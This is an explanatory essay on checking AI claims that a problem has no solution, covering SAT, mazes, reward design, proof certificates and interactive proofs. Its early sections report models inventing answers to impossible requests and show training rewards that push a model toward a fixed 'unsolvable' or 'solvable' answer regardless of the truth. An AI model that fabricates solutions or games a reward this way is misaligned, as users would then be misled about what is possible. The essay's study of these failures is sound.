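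Models that anyone can download show the same weakness on coding requests. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a test of 17 such models on 270 requests that no program could satisfy and 91 solvable ones. The models complied with the impossible requests far more often than they refused. When a request was impossible in theory, for example because it contradicted itself, models with up to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) invented an answer 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. Some reasoning models deliberated until they reached their output limit and never answered.

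### Formulas with and without a solution

The detailed comparisons on SAT formulas used older models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the test designs are still useful for testing newer models.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models, the strongest of which was GPT-5, released in 2025. They started with formulas that have no solution and made one small edit to each, which gave it one. The following formula shows the idea:

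(x or y)(x or not y)(not x or z)(not x or not z)

The first two clauses require x to be true, and the last two then require z to be both true and false, so the formula has no solution. Changing "not x" to "x" in the last clause gives the formula a solution, with x and z both true.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model classified both members of a pair correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% on such pairs but gets no pair right. Many of the models behaved similarly. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of about 50%. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50 variables, where only about a fifth of its runs finished in time.

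Random formulas can hide this bias. In another experiment, most of the models scored close to 100% on formulas with 3.5 clauses per variable, nearly all of which have solutions, but close to zero on formulas with at least five, which rarely have solutions. Not every model leaned towards "yes". OpenAI's o1 answered "unsatisfiable" more readily than the other leading models.

Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, found a similar gap in Llama3-70B, a model from 2024. On formulas of moderate difficulty, it answered correctly for 52.6% of those with a solution but only 15.9% of those without. The true gap is probably wider, because a "satisfiable" answer counted only if the model also gave a valid setting of the variables, while an "unsatisfiable" answer needed no support.

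The model's written reasoning suggests a cause. When a formula had no solution, the model tended to propose settings and check them, which is a sensible way to find a solution but not to prove that none exists. When Sourav and Balwani told it to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences of each and look for contradictions, its accuracy on a set of unsatisfiable formulas rose from 13.3% to 85%.

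That is a large improvement, but a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100% on the same set. Only a test that includes satisfiable formulas can show whether such a prompt improves a model's judgement or just makes it answer "unsatisfiable" more often.

### Training models on blocked mazes

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to recognise unsolvable problems. To make an unsolvable maze, their program generates a solvable one, finds a junction that every valid path passes through and puts an obstacle there. A breadth-first search then confirms that no path remains. Blocking the gap at (2,1) turns maze A into maze B in the same way.

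They built solvable and unsolvable versions of four other kinds of puzzle or problem:

- **Game24:** The task is to make 24 from a few whole numbers using arithmetic. A program tries every possible expression and keeps sets of numbers for which none works.
- **Hamiltonian paths and cycles:** The task is to visit every point of a network exactly once. The program removes connections, and a SAT solver confirms that no such route is left.
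- **Hitori:** The player blacks out repeated numbers in a grid under certain rules. The program adds constraints that conflict.
- **Competition mathematics:** An AI model plants a contradiction in a problem from the AIME, an American contest, and a model then checks that the result is unsolvable. People also checked the problems used for testing.

The training set had 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems, and the test set had 458 and 441. Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem several times and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. The rewards were:

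| Reply | Problem has a solution | Problem has none |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented solution | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |

A model could also reply that a problem was beyond its capabilities, which let it report finding no solution without claiming that none existed. The reward for this reply was proportional to τ − β, where β is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that were correct and τ is a target that rose towards 1 during training. The reward was therefore positive only when the share of correct attempts was below the target.

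The next table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, before and after training.

| | Easy mazes | Hard mazes | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable problems solved | 32.7% → 96.5% | 13.3% → 65.8% | 43.4% → 69.4% |
| Unsolvable problems recognised | 55.6% → 98.9% | 64.5% → 89.0% | 38.8% → 87.5% |
| Invented solutions, at most | 44.4% → 1.1% | 35.5% → 11.0% | 61.2% → 12.5% |
| Solvable problems called unsolvable, at most | 67.3% → 3.5% | 86.7% → 34.2% | 56.6% → 30.6% |

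The last two rows are upper limits calculated from the first two. Peng and colleagues don't report a separate rate for either error, and the remainders also include other failures, such as wrong paths through solvable mazes.

In a test on 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable hard mazes, the trained model correctly called 89 of the unsolvable ones unsolvable, but it may have said the same of as many as 34 solvable ones. At that upper limit, more than a quarter of its "unsolvable" answers would be wrong. It never used the option to say that a maze was beyond its capabilities.

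The training carried over unevenly to new puzzles. The model's recognition of unsolvable cases rose from 69% to 87% on logic puzzles of a kind not in the training set, but only from 0% to 15.8% on sliding-tile puzzles.

Much larger models also varied between tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model in late 2025, recognised 91% of the unsolvable hard mazes but only 21.2% of the unsolvable contest problems, although it solved 95% of the solvable ones.

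### How training can favour one answer

An automatic checker can reward a valid path through a maze by inspecting it, even if nobody knew beforehand that the maze had a way out. A bare "no solution" includes nothing to inspect, so the checker can reward it only if the designers have already determined by other means whether the maze has a solution, as Peng and colleagues did with breadth-first search. Training only on problems with solutions is simplest, but then "no solution" is never the right answer during training.

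The rewards in the study by Peng and colleagues show what this can do. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability p that a problem has no solution, and would solve it with probability s if it has one. Leaving aside the option of giving up, its expected rewards are

- (1 − p) × s for attempting a solution
- p − 0.5 × (1 − p) for answering "unsolvable".

If every training problem has a solution, p is 0. An attempt then earns s on average, while answering "unsolvable" always loses half a point, so the model scores best by never giving that answer. After Qwen3-1.7B was trained this way, its recognition of unsolvable problems fell from 41.7% to 4.2%.

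Such a collapse does not always happen. The larger Qwen3-4B improved slightly under the same conditions, from 38.8% to 44.4%. When training used only solvable problems and had no penalty for false "unsolvable" answers, Qwen3-4B's rate rose to 62.6%, but a Llama 3 model's rate fell from 34.6% to 4.1%.

Adding unsolvable problems can create the opposite bias. If half the problems have no solution and the model cannot tell which, an attempt has an average reward of s/2, where s is the fraction of solvable problems the model can solve. Answering "unsolvable" has an average reward of 0.25, so the model does better by always giving that answer unless s is greater than one half.

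After the full training, Qwen3-1.7B recognised 95.2% of the unsolvable easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones. A program that printed "unsolvable" for every maze would score 100% on the unsolvable mazes and 0% on the rest, so a high score on unsolvable mazes doesn't by itself show that a model can tell which mazes have a solution.

A heavier penalty discourages false "unsolvable" answers but also some correct ones. When Peng and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2 in a shorter training run, recognition of unsolvable problems fell from 75.8% to 69.4%, while accuracy on solvable ones rose by less than one percentage point.

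### Wei's argument about verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He argued that training works best when people agree on what counts as a good solution and a checker can test a solution within seconds, test many at once, measure quality accurately and rank solutions from better to worse.

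Wei's examples of easy checking, such as a completed sudoku or a working website, are proposed solutions. He also notes that some claims, such as that a new diet is healthy, take far longer to check than to make. A bare claim that no solution exists is often one of these.

He suggests getting round the difficulty by doing some of the work in advance. Anyone with an answer key can check the answer to a contest problem at once. The blocked mazes are an answer key for "no" answers, so his argument covers them. But such a key exists only for problems that someone has already settled or built with a known answer, so it can't be used to reward a correct "no" on a large problem that nobody has settled.

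Even a perfect answer key is a poor test of how a model reached a bare "no". A random line across a large maze will almost never be a legal path to the exit, so a correct path is good evidence that the model can find paths. But if half the mazes have no way out, a model that guesses will get about half its yes/no answers right. A correct "no" scores the same whether it came from a lucky guess or a thorough search, so the check doesn't meet Wei's condition that it should measure quality accurately.

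One of Wei's examples has a similar gap. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeatedly generating and testing candidates, looked for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can measure each proposed arrangement and reward improvements, but this does not rule out a smaller hexagon.

A model can earn a reward for answering "no" on an unsettled problem if it also supplies a proof that a checker can test. The difficulty is then finding a checker that can follow the proof.

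### Checkers that learn

Exact checkers exist for formal proofs, but most AI reasoning is in ordinary language. Developers therefore train models to judge whether each step follows from the ones before. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies these learned checkers mathematically and distinguishes soundness errors, where the checker accepts a wrong step, from completeness errors, where it rejects a correct one.

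Soundness errors usually do more damage, because the model goes on to build on the wrong step. After a completeness error, it can simply try again. Suppose an argument needs 20 steps, a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and it has up to five independent tries at each. Without a checker, only 12% of its arguments would be free of errors. A perfect checker would raise this to more than 99.9%. Two imperfect checkers would give very different results:

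| Checker's fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepts 10% of wrong steps | About 20% of arguments contain an error |
| Rejects 10% of correct steps | About 0.5% of arguments remain unfinished |

Balcan and colleagues let a designer set a "soundness budget", the number of soundness errors the checker may make while learning. The aim is to make as few mistakes overall as possible within it. With a budget of zero, the checker must reject every step it is unsure of. In some cases, allowing one more soundness error prevents an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors.

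The case for tolerating completeness errors, in which a checker rejects correct steps, depends on the system trying again or reporting that it found no answer. If the system instead prints "No solution" after its last try, as the one built by Bhat and colleagues does, these errors can lead a user to believe that a solvable problem has no solution.

Checking that each step is valid is not enough to show that an argument is complete. Balcan and colleagues note that their definition does not require a chain of valid steps to make progress towards an answer. An AI could correctly show that three of a maze's four exits are unreachable and then stop. Every step would be valid, but the argument would not cover the fourth exit. If the AI then concluded that there is no way out, the checker would have to reject that last step.

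### Testing a model before relying on its "no"

When an AI says there is no solution, the person should first ask which of the three answers it meant. If it claims that none exists but can't prove it, the claim deserves only as much trust as the AI's record on similar problems justifies.

To measure a model's track record, a person can give it problems with known answers, about half of them unsolvable, and count how often it says "no" when a solution exists and how often it says "yes" when none exists. Replies such as "I found none" belong in a separate count. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish a careful model from one that always gives the same answer.

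The test problems should match the real ones in kind and size, since GPT-5 did much worse with 50 variables than with 25. The prompt and the permitted answers should also be the same as in real use. The test is worth repeating from time to time, especially after an update, because Opus 5's results changed so much within about a day.

A small test cannot show that an error is very rare. If a model never answers "no" on 50 solvable problems, its true error rate on such problems could still be as high as about 6%.

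Large test problems are hard to obtain because the tester needs to know their answers. One way around this is to construct problems with a known answer. The tester can make a solvable maze by drawing a path first and adding walls around it, or an unsolvable one by blocking a junction that every path uses. But a single planted obstacle may be easier for a model to spot than the many scattered walls that close off another maze, so a good score on planted cases may overstate how reliable the model's "no" is on other problems.

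## Checking a proof that no solution exists

If an AI's "no" comes with a proof that people can check, they don't need to rely on the AI's track record. For maze B, the proof is the wall of four blocked cells in row 2. Fok and Weld called the maze task one-sided because the AI explains its answers with paths, and a path can never confirm a "no". If the AI could also point to walls, both answers would be easy to check.

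### Walls and closed sets

A wall doesn't have to be straight. In maze C, three blocked cells that touch only at their corners cut off the start:

```
Maze C

S . # .
. # . .
# . . .
. . . E
```

Moves go only up, down, left or right, so a path can't pass between two blocked cells that touch at a corner. A person checks a wall by confirming that every cell in it is blocked and touches the next one at a side or corner. The wall must also separate S from E, either by running from one edge of the grid to another or by forming a ring around S or E. Every maze without a way out has such a wall.

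A proof can also take the form of a closed set, which is a list of open cells with three properties:

1. The start is on the list.
2. The exit is not on the list.
3. Every open neighbour of a cell on the list is also on the list.

The walker starts on the list and no legal move leads off it, so the walker never reaches the exit. In maze B, the top row is a closed set. In maze C, the cells (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) form one. If a breadth-first search ends without reaching the exit, all the cells it labelled form a closed set.

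A program can check a closed set with at most four lookups per cell. A person would probably find a wall easier to check, because a closed set in a large maze may have dozens of side corridors, and a leak in any of them would invalidate the proof. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the AI drew only paths, so the results don't show how well people check walls.

If the AI overlooks a gap in its wall, the proof fails, but the maze may still have no way out because the gap may lead to a dead end. A failed proof therefore leaves open whether the maze can be solved, as a failed path does.

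### Proving that no shorter path exists

Distance labels can prove that a path is the shortest. Suppose someone writes a number in every open cell, with 0 at the start, so that the numbers in neighbouring open cells never differ by more than 1. Each move then raises the number by at most 1, so every path from the start to the exit has at least as many moves as the exit's number. If a path has exactly that many moves, no other path is shorter.

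Here are the labels for maze A with the start moved to the top right corner:

```
3 2 1 0
4 # # #
5 6 7 8
6 7 8 9
```

The checker confirms that the start is labelled 0 and compares the 15 pairs of neighbouring open cells. The exit is labelled 9, so no path has fewer than nine moves. A path with nine moves exists, so it is the shortest.

The checker can ignore how the AI chose the labels, because labels that pass can understate the distance to the exit but never overstate it. If the AI labelled the exit 10, the check would fail, because a neighbouring cell has the label 8. If the AI labelled every cell 0, the check would succeed but prove only that a path has at least zero moves.

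Labels would also fill the gap in Fok and Weld's task with three exits. Suppose the AI labels the exits 30, 34 and 41 but has overlooked a 25-move path to the exit labelled 34. The label would have to rise by more than 1 in a single move somewhere along that path, and the checker would find that move.

In maze B, we can label the open cells in the top row 0 and every other open cell 1,000,000. No open cell in the top row has an open neighbour below it, so these labels pass the check. They prove that any path to the exit has at least a million moves. But a path that repeats no cell has at most 11 moves in a maze with 12 open cells, so no path exists.

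### Problems with short proofs for both answers

In 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds wrote that an assistant who claims to have found the best possible solution should also give the supervisor information that makes it easy to verify that nothing better exists. Edmonds called a theorem that guarantees such information a "good characterization". In modern terms, such a theorem places the problem in both NP and coNP.

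A standard example is the flow of water through a network of pipes. In the network below, water enters at s and leaves at t, passing through junctions a and b.

| Pipe | Capacity | Flow | From {s, a} to {b, t}? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s to a | 4 | 3 | no |
| s to b | 2 | 2 | yes |
| a to b | 1 | 1 | yes |
| a to t | 2 | 2 | yes |
| b to t | 5 | 3 | no |

The flow column proves that the network can carry 5 units. No pipe exceeds its capacity, and as much water leaves each junction as enters it. The last column proves that the network can't carry more. All the water has to cross from {s, a} to {b, t}, and the three pipes that cross have a total capacity of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Such a set of pipes is called a cut, and a wall in a maze is a cut with a capacity of zero. Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the largest flow always equals the smallest cut, so a proof of this kind exists for every network.

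Prime numbers also have short proofs, although these are less obvious than a divisor for a composite number. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed how to write one. To prove that 97 is prime, one factors 96 into 2⁵ × 3 and supplies the number 5. The checker then calculates three remainders on division by 97:

- 5⁹⁶ leaves 1.
- 5⁴⁸ leaves 96. The exponent is 96 / 2.
- 5³² leaves 35. The exponent is 96 / 3.

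Together these show that the powers of 5, modulo 97, don't return to 1 until the 96th. They therefore take 96 different values, none of which shares a divisor greater than 1 with 97. These values must be all the numbers from 1 to 96, so 97 is prime. For a larger number n, the proof also has to show in the same way that the factors of n − 1 are prime, but Pratt proved that the total length remains polynomial in the number of digits of n.

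Short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers don't guarantee a fast way to find them. For example, a single divisor would be enough to prove that 8,633 has one between 2 and 50. It has none, and the certificate for that is the factorisation 89 × 97, with proofs that both numbers are prime. The general problem is in both NP and coNP, but nobody has published a polynomial-time method for factoring on an ordinary computer. A polynomial-time method for testing primality came 27 years after Pratt's certificates.

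### NP versus coNP

No one has found a good characterization for SAT, three-colouring or any other NP-complete problem. Finding one for SAT would prove that NP equals coNP. Every problem in NP reduces to SAT, so an instance with the answer "no" becomes a formula that has no solution, and a short proof of this would also certify the answer for the original instance.

If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because a program could settle both answers quickly without a certificate. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. But the reverse doesn't follow, which leaves three possibilities:

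| | Solving the hardest SAT formulas | Proofs for formulas with no solution |
|---|---|---|
| P = NP | Polynomial time | Short, and a program can find them in polynomial time |
| P ≠ NP but NP = coNP | More than polynomial time | Always short, but not always quick to find |
| NP ≠ coNP | More than polynomial time | Sometimes longer than any polynomial |

In the middle case, one-sidedness would disappear for the person checking an answer but not for the AI that has to find the proof.

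Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow restated the question in 1979 in terms of proof systems. They defined a proof system as a polynomial-time checker that reads a formula and a proposed proof. The checker must be sound and complete, meaning that it accepts some proof for a formula exactly when the formula has no solution. The definition does not limit the proof's length.

By the Cook–Reckhow theorem, NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has a polynomial-length proof for every formula without a solution. If such a system exists, its proofs are the short certificates that put SAT in coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, the checker for those certificates is such a system. Proving that NP and coNP differ therefore requires showing that no proof system has polynomial-length proofs for all formulas without solutions.

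The question was still open in early December 2026, since a proof that NP ≠ coNP would also have settled P versus NP. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on December 3, that there are no good approaches to P versus NP and he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A week earlier, Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far", after AI systems had settled several old questions about the limits of computation within days. Even if Aaronson is right, NP versus coNP could remain open, because P ≠ NP is not known to rule out NP = coNP (the middle row of the table).

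### A proof in three steps

The four-clause formula from the previous section has no solution:

(x or y)(x or not y)(not x or z)(not x or not z)

One can prove that a set of clauses has no solution with a single rule called resolution. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, the rule combines everything else in the two clauses into a new clause. From (A or v) and (B or not v), it derives (A or B). If the original clauses hold, the new one must too, because A has to be true if v is false, and B has to be true if v is true.

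| Step | From | Derived clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x or y) and (x or not y) | (x) |
| 2 | (not x or z) and (not x or not z) | (not x) |
| 3 | (x) and (not x) | the empty clause |

The empty clause contains no literals, so no assignment of truth values can make it true. The formula implies the empty clause, so no assignment can make the formula true either.

A checker must confirm that the proof starts from clauses in the original formula and that each step follows the resolution rule, but it doesn't have to try the eight possible settings. Resolution is sound, so it can't derive the empty clause from a formula that has a solution. It is also complete, so it can refute every formula that has no solution.

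### Proofs from SAT solvers

A CDCL solver, the usual kind, can write each clause it learns from a contradiction to a file as it goes. If the formula has no solution, the finished file is a proof of that. The most common format is called DRAT. With 1, 2 and 3 standing for x, y and z, and a 0 marking the end of each line, a DRAT proof for the formula above is:

```
1 0
0
```

The first line adds the clause (x) and the second adds the empty clause. To test the first line, the checker assumes that x is false. The clause (x or y) then requires y to be true, which makes (x or not y) false, so x must be true. To test the second line, the checker starts with x true, as just shown. The third clause then requires z to be true, which makes the fourth clause false.

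DRAT files can also include instructions to delete clauses that are no longer needed, which saves memory. The format also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. Solvers can use such clauses to define new variables.

Searching for the right clauses at each step takes the checker time. The LRAT format removes this search by listing them. If the four original clauses have the numbers 1 to 4, the same proof becomes:

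```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which is (x), and lists clauses 1 and 2 for the checker to use. The next line adds the empty clause as clause 6 and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4. One program can translate a DRAT file into LRAT, and a much simpler program can check the result. If the translator makes a mistake, the LRAT check fails.

Researchers have used proof assistants to prove that several LRAT checkers are correct. Anyone who uses one of these checkers doesn't have to trust the solver, which may have tens of thousands of lines of code, or the translator. They still have to trust that the formula represents the original problem. The SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers, requires entrants in its main track to support their "unsatisfiable" answers with proofs.

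### Proofs of 200 terabytes and more

A Schur colouring gives each whole number from 1 to n one of k colours so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c, even if a and b are equal. Two colours are enough for n = 4 if 1 and 4 are red and 2 and 3 are blue.

The proof that n cannot be 5 takes only a few lines. Suppose 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 must be blue. But 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

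With five colours, the largest possible n is 160. Marijn Heule proved this in 2017 with a SAT solver. The proof that no such colouring exists for 161 takes up about two petabytes, and reading it at one gigabyte per second would take about 23 days. A formally verified checker accepted the proof.

A year earlier, Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek had solved a similar problem about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to n with two colours so that no triple is all one colour.

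| Problem | Largest n with a colouring | Certificate for that colouring | Proof that n + 1 has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, two colours | 7,824 | 7,824 colours, less than one kilobyte | About 200 terabytes |
| Schur, five colours | 160 | 160 colours | About 2 petabytes |

For the Pythagorean triples problem, the proof of "no" is about 200 billion times as long as the certificate for "yes". However, the solver's proofs are not necessarily the shortest, and nobody has ruled out a proof that would fit on a page.

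### When resolution needs very long proofs

For some formulas, every resolution proof that no solution exists is long. The best-known example is the pigeonhole formula for n + 1 pigeons and n holes. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of its shortest such proof grows exponentially with n. Any proof that a standard CDCL solver finds can be turned into a resolution proof of similar length, so such a solver could not refute large pigeonhole formulas quickly even if it always guessed as well as possible.

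A proof system can avoid this problem by letting proofs define new variables. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that pigeonhole formulas then have polynomial-length proofs. Suppose 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes, with one pigeon per hole. The argument removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If this leaves a pigeon without a hole, that pigeon moves to the hole the removed pigeon used, so 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons in one hole, which is impossible. The new variables describe where the pigeons are after each round. DRAT allows these definitions, but solvers rarely find useful ones without help.

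#### A game between a prover and an adversary

One way to prove that short proofs don't exist is to imagine a game in which an adversary pretends to know a solution to a formula that has none. A prover exposes the lie by working backwards from the last line of a supposed proof that no solution exists.

In the three-step proof above, the adversary has to admit that the empty clause is false. The prover then asks about (x) and (not x), the clauses from which the empty clause was derived. The adversary must call at least one of them false, say (x). The prover asks about (x or y) and (x or not y). Both belong to the original formula, so the adversary has to call them true. But (x) follows from them, so the adversary has contradicted itself.

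If an adversary can stay consistent against every short proof, then no short proof is correct. *Efficient adversaries* (Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov, 2026) shows that a fast randomised program can act as this adversary in several known cases. One result concerns a pigeonhole formula with n holes and about 2^(n^(1/5)) pigeons. The program stays consistent with a probability of at least 90% against any resolution proof with fewer than roughly 2^(n^(1/4)) steps.

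Applying this approach to ever stronger proof systems might eventually show that NP and coNP differ. Khaniki and colleagues write that it has so far worked only for very weak systems. Researchers have no such result for Frege systems, which use rules like those in a logic textbook, or even for a restricted kind of Frege system whose lines can test whether a count is odd or even.

Khaniki and colleagues also give a possible reason why the result is hard to prove for strong systems. Suppose someone built a fast adversary for a strong system called Extended Frege, for certain formulas about the difficulty of SAT. Under an additional assumption, it would yield a fast way to tell formulas with a solution from formulas with a short Extended Frege proof that they have none. Many researchers doubt that such a method exists, so a proof for strong systems may require a different kind of argument.

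The November 2026 proof that VP and VNP differ doesn't fill this gap. Khaniki and colleagues mention a theorem that long proofs in a certain algebraic system would imply that VP and VNP differ, not the reverse.

### A count of zero as a proof

The algorithms that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 count the solutions of a formula. If the count is zero, a complete record of the run proves that the formula has no solution, and a checker can verify the record by repeating the arithmetic. So every 3-SAT formula without a solution has a proof of subexponential length.

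Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, use an imaginary dial, T, to explain the method in the main text of OpenAI's paper. At T = 0, the program works on the original formula. Turning the dial gradually changes some of the clauses until the formula splits into parts that are easy to count separately. The program then works backwards to find the count at T = 0.

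The four-clause formula shows the idea on a small scale:

1. For each setting, give a clause the score 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Multiply the four scores and add up the products for all eight settings. The total is the number of solutions.
2. Replace x with (1 − T)x in the last two clauses. Their scores become 1 − (1 − T)x(1 − z) and 1 − (1 − T)xz.
3. At T = 1, both of these scores are always 1, so z no longer has any connection to x. The first two clauses allow two settings of x and y, and z can take either value. The total is 2 × 2 = 4.
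4. The total changes in a straight line as T changes, with a slope of 4. At T = 0 it is therefore 4 − 4 = 0, and the formula has no solution.

For larger formulas, the total follows a more complicated curve, so the program needs several dial positions and more information about the curve at each one. Dias and Lima explain that finding the curve's slopes takes the most computation.

For some large formulas, these proofs are much shorter than any resolution proof. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that resolution almost always needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c > 0, to refute random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and enough clauses per variable to make a solution very unlikely. The record of a counting run has at most 2^O(n / √log n) steps for such formulas, which is fewer once n is large enough.

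None of this helps anyone check a real answer, because OpenAI's algorithm saves no work on any formula small enough for a computer to store. Checking the record also takes as long as producing it, so a person with an AI's record might as well run the algorithm again.

The new proofs are also far from polynomial length. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the exponent is still n^(1−o(1)), which grows faster than n^0.99 or any other fixed power of n below 1. In 1990, Stearns and Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to such a power. The hypothesis remains plausible, but it concerns only the time needed to solve a formula, so even if it is true, much shorter proofs might exist that no fast algorithm can find.

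A claim about the exact number of solutions is harder to certify than a claim that one exists. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) note in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* that nobody knows of polynomial-length certificates for such counts, and that their existence would imply NP = coNP. This is because a certificate for a count of zero would prove that a formula has no solution.

### Explaining to a person why there is no solution

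A checker can convince a person that a two-petabyte proof is correct without giving them any idea why no solution exists. Someone whose timetable is impossible usually wants to know which requirements clash. A minimal conflicting set identifies requirements that cannot all be met together, but where dropping any one would allow the rest to be met.

Suppose a meeting has to meet these five requirements:

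- **A:** It lasts two hours.
- **B:** It ends by 12:00, when Ana leaves.
- **C:** It starts no earlier than 11:00, when Ben arrives.
- **D:** It avoids 13:00 to 14:00, when the room is closed.
- **E:** It starts no earlier than 10:00, when Carla arrives.

A program can find a minimal conflicting set by removing one requirement at a time. If the rest still conflict, it leaves that requirement out for good. Otherwise it puts the requirement back. Without A, a one-hour meeting at 11:00 would work, so A goes back. Without B, the meeting could start at 14:00, and without C, it could start at 10:00, so both go back. The conflict remains without D and E, so they stay out. The result is A, B and C, and it's easy to see that two hours don't fit between 11:00 and 12:00.

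The same method can reduce a map that can't be coloured with three colours to a smaller set of borders that still makes this impossible. The map of the 48 adjoining US states has more than a hundred borders, but ten are enough to rule out three colours. Five are between Nevada and its neighbours, and the other five are between neighbours that border each other. If any of these ten borders were removed, three colours would be enough for the six states.

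Fixing one conflict may not make the problem solvable, because there may be others. West Virginia also has five neighbours that form a closed ring around it, so the US map would still need four colours if Nevada were removed. An AI that reports one minimal conflicting set has proved that the problem has no solution, but not that resolving that conflict would make it solvable.

A minimal conflicting set can also be too large to help a person understand why no solution exists, even when the reason is simple. The formula for 21 pigeons and 20 holes has no solution because there are more pigeons than holes. Its minimal conflicting set is the whole formula, all 4,221 clauses, because removing any one of them would give it a solution.

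#### Plans

In AI planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In 2017, Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert developed certificates that prove a planning task has no solution. One kind generalises the closed set in a maze to a set of situations that includes the starting one, excludes every goal, and has no action leading out of it. The set may be too large to list, so the certificate describes it with a logical formula that a checker can test.

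The 15-puzzle shows how short such a description can be. The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty space in a four-by-four frame, and each move slides a tile into the space. In a famous version, the player has to swap tiles 14 and 15 and return everything else, including the space, to its original position.

Each move swaps a tile with the space. If the frame is coloured like a chessboard, each move also takes the space to a square of the other colour, so the space can return to its original square only after an even number of swaps. But exchanging only tiles 14 and 15 takes an odd number of swaps, so the task is impossible. The argument describes a set of about ten trillion positions that no move can leave, and a person can check the argument without looking at any of them.

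#### Robot movements

A proof that a robot arm cannot move safely from its starting pose to its goal needs a surface that separates the two in the space of possible poses and consists entirely of poses in which the arm would hit something. Sihui Li and Neil Dantam developed a program that learns from sample poses where such a surface might be. It then divides the surface into small pieces and checks that every pose in each piece causes a collision. An error in the learned surface doesn't lead the program to report wrongly that no safe movement exists, because the check would find any part of the surface where the arm doesn't collide.

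The number of pieces in the wall grows quickly with the number of joints. If each piece spans 1% of each joint's range, a simple wall needs about 100 pieces for an arm with two joints and about 10 billion for an arm with six.

No one can picture a five-dimensional surface, so a person has to leave this check to a program or ask for a different explanation. A person can check "The only opening is 10 cm wide and the gripper is 12 cm wide" with a ruler, provided they also confirm that there is no other opening and that the gripper can't pass through sideways.

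## Questioning the AI when the proof is too long to read

A program can check a two-petabyte proof, but for some "no" answers nobody knows a proof short enough even for a program to read. A checker may still be able to confirm such an answer by questioning the AI. If the AI can't predict the questions, and could answer them all correctly only if its claim were true, a series of correct answers is strong evidence for the claim.

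### Telling two graphs apart

Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A renumbering that works is a certificate for "yes". A "no" means that every renumbering fails, and a graph with 20 points has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. These two graphs both have six points and six edges:

```
Graph 1 (a ring):         1–2  2–3  3–4  4–5  5–6  1–6
Graph 2 (two triangles):  1–2  2–3  1–3  4–5  5–6  4–6
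```

The two graphs are easy to tell apart because only graph 2 contains triangles, but no known kind of short proof works for every pair of graphs that differ. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (2026) gives a method for deciding whether two graphs with n points differ, but it takes n^O(log n) steps, which is still more than polynomial.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, published in 1991, showed how to check a "no" without a written proof:

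1. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs and keeps the result secret.
2. The checker renumbers that graph's points at random and sends the AI the new list of edges.
3. The AI says which graph the list came from.
4. The checker compares the reply with the coin toss and rejects the claim if they differ.

Suppose the checker sends the list 1–4, 1–6, 2–3, 2–5, 3–5, 4–6. Points 1, 4 and 6 form a triangle, so the list came from graph 2.

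If the graphs really differ, a renumbered copy of one is never a copy of the other, so every list has exactly one correct reply. An honest AI with enough computing power always gives that reply.

If the graphs are isomorphic, any list the checker might send is equally likely to have come from either one, so even an AI with unlimited computing power can guess the coin toss correctly only half the time. The probability that it guesses correctly in all 20 rounds is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Goldreich and colleagues send all the lists at once, which gives the same bound.

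The bound fails if the AI can see or predict the coin tosses. It applies only to a single attempt, so an AI that can start again after every failure will eventually pass by luck.

Unlike a written proof, a record of these rounds should convince only the person who tossed the coins, because anyone could forge one by tossing coins and writing down the matching replies.

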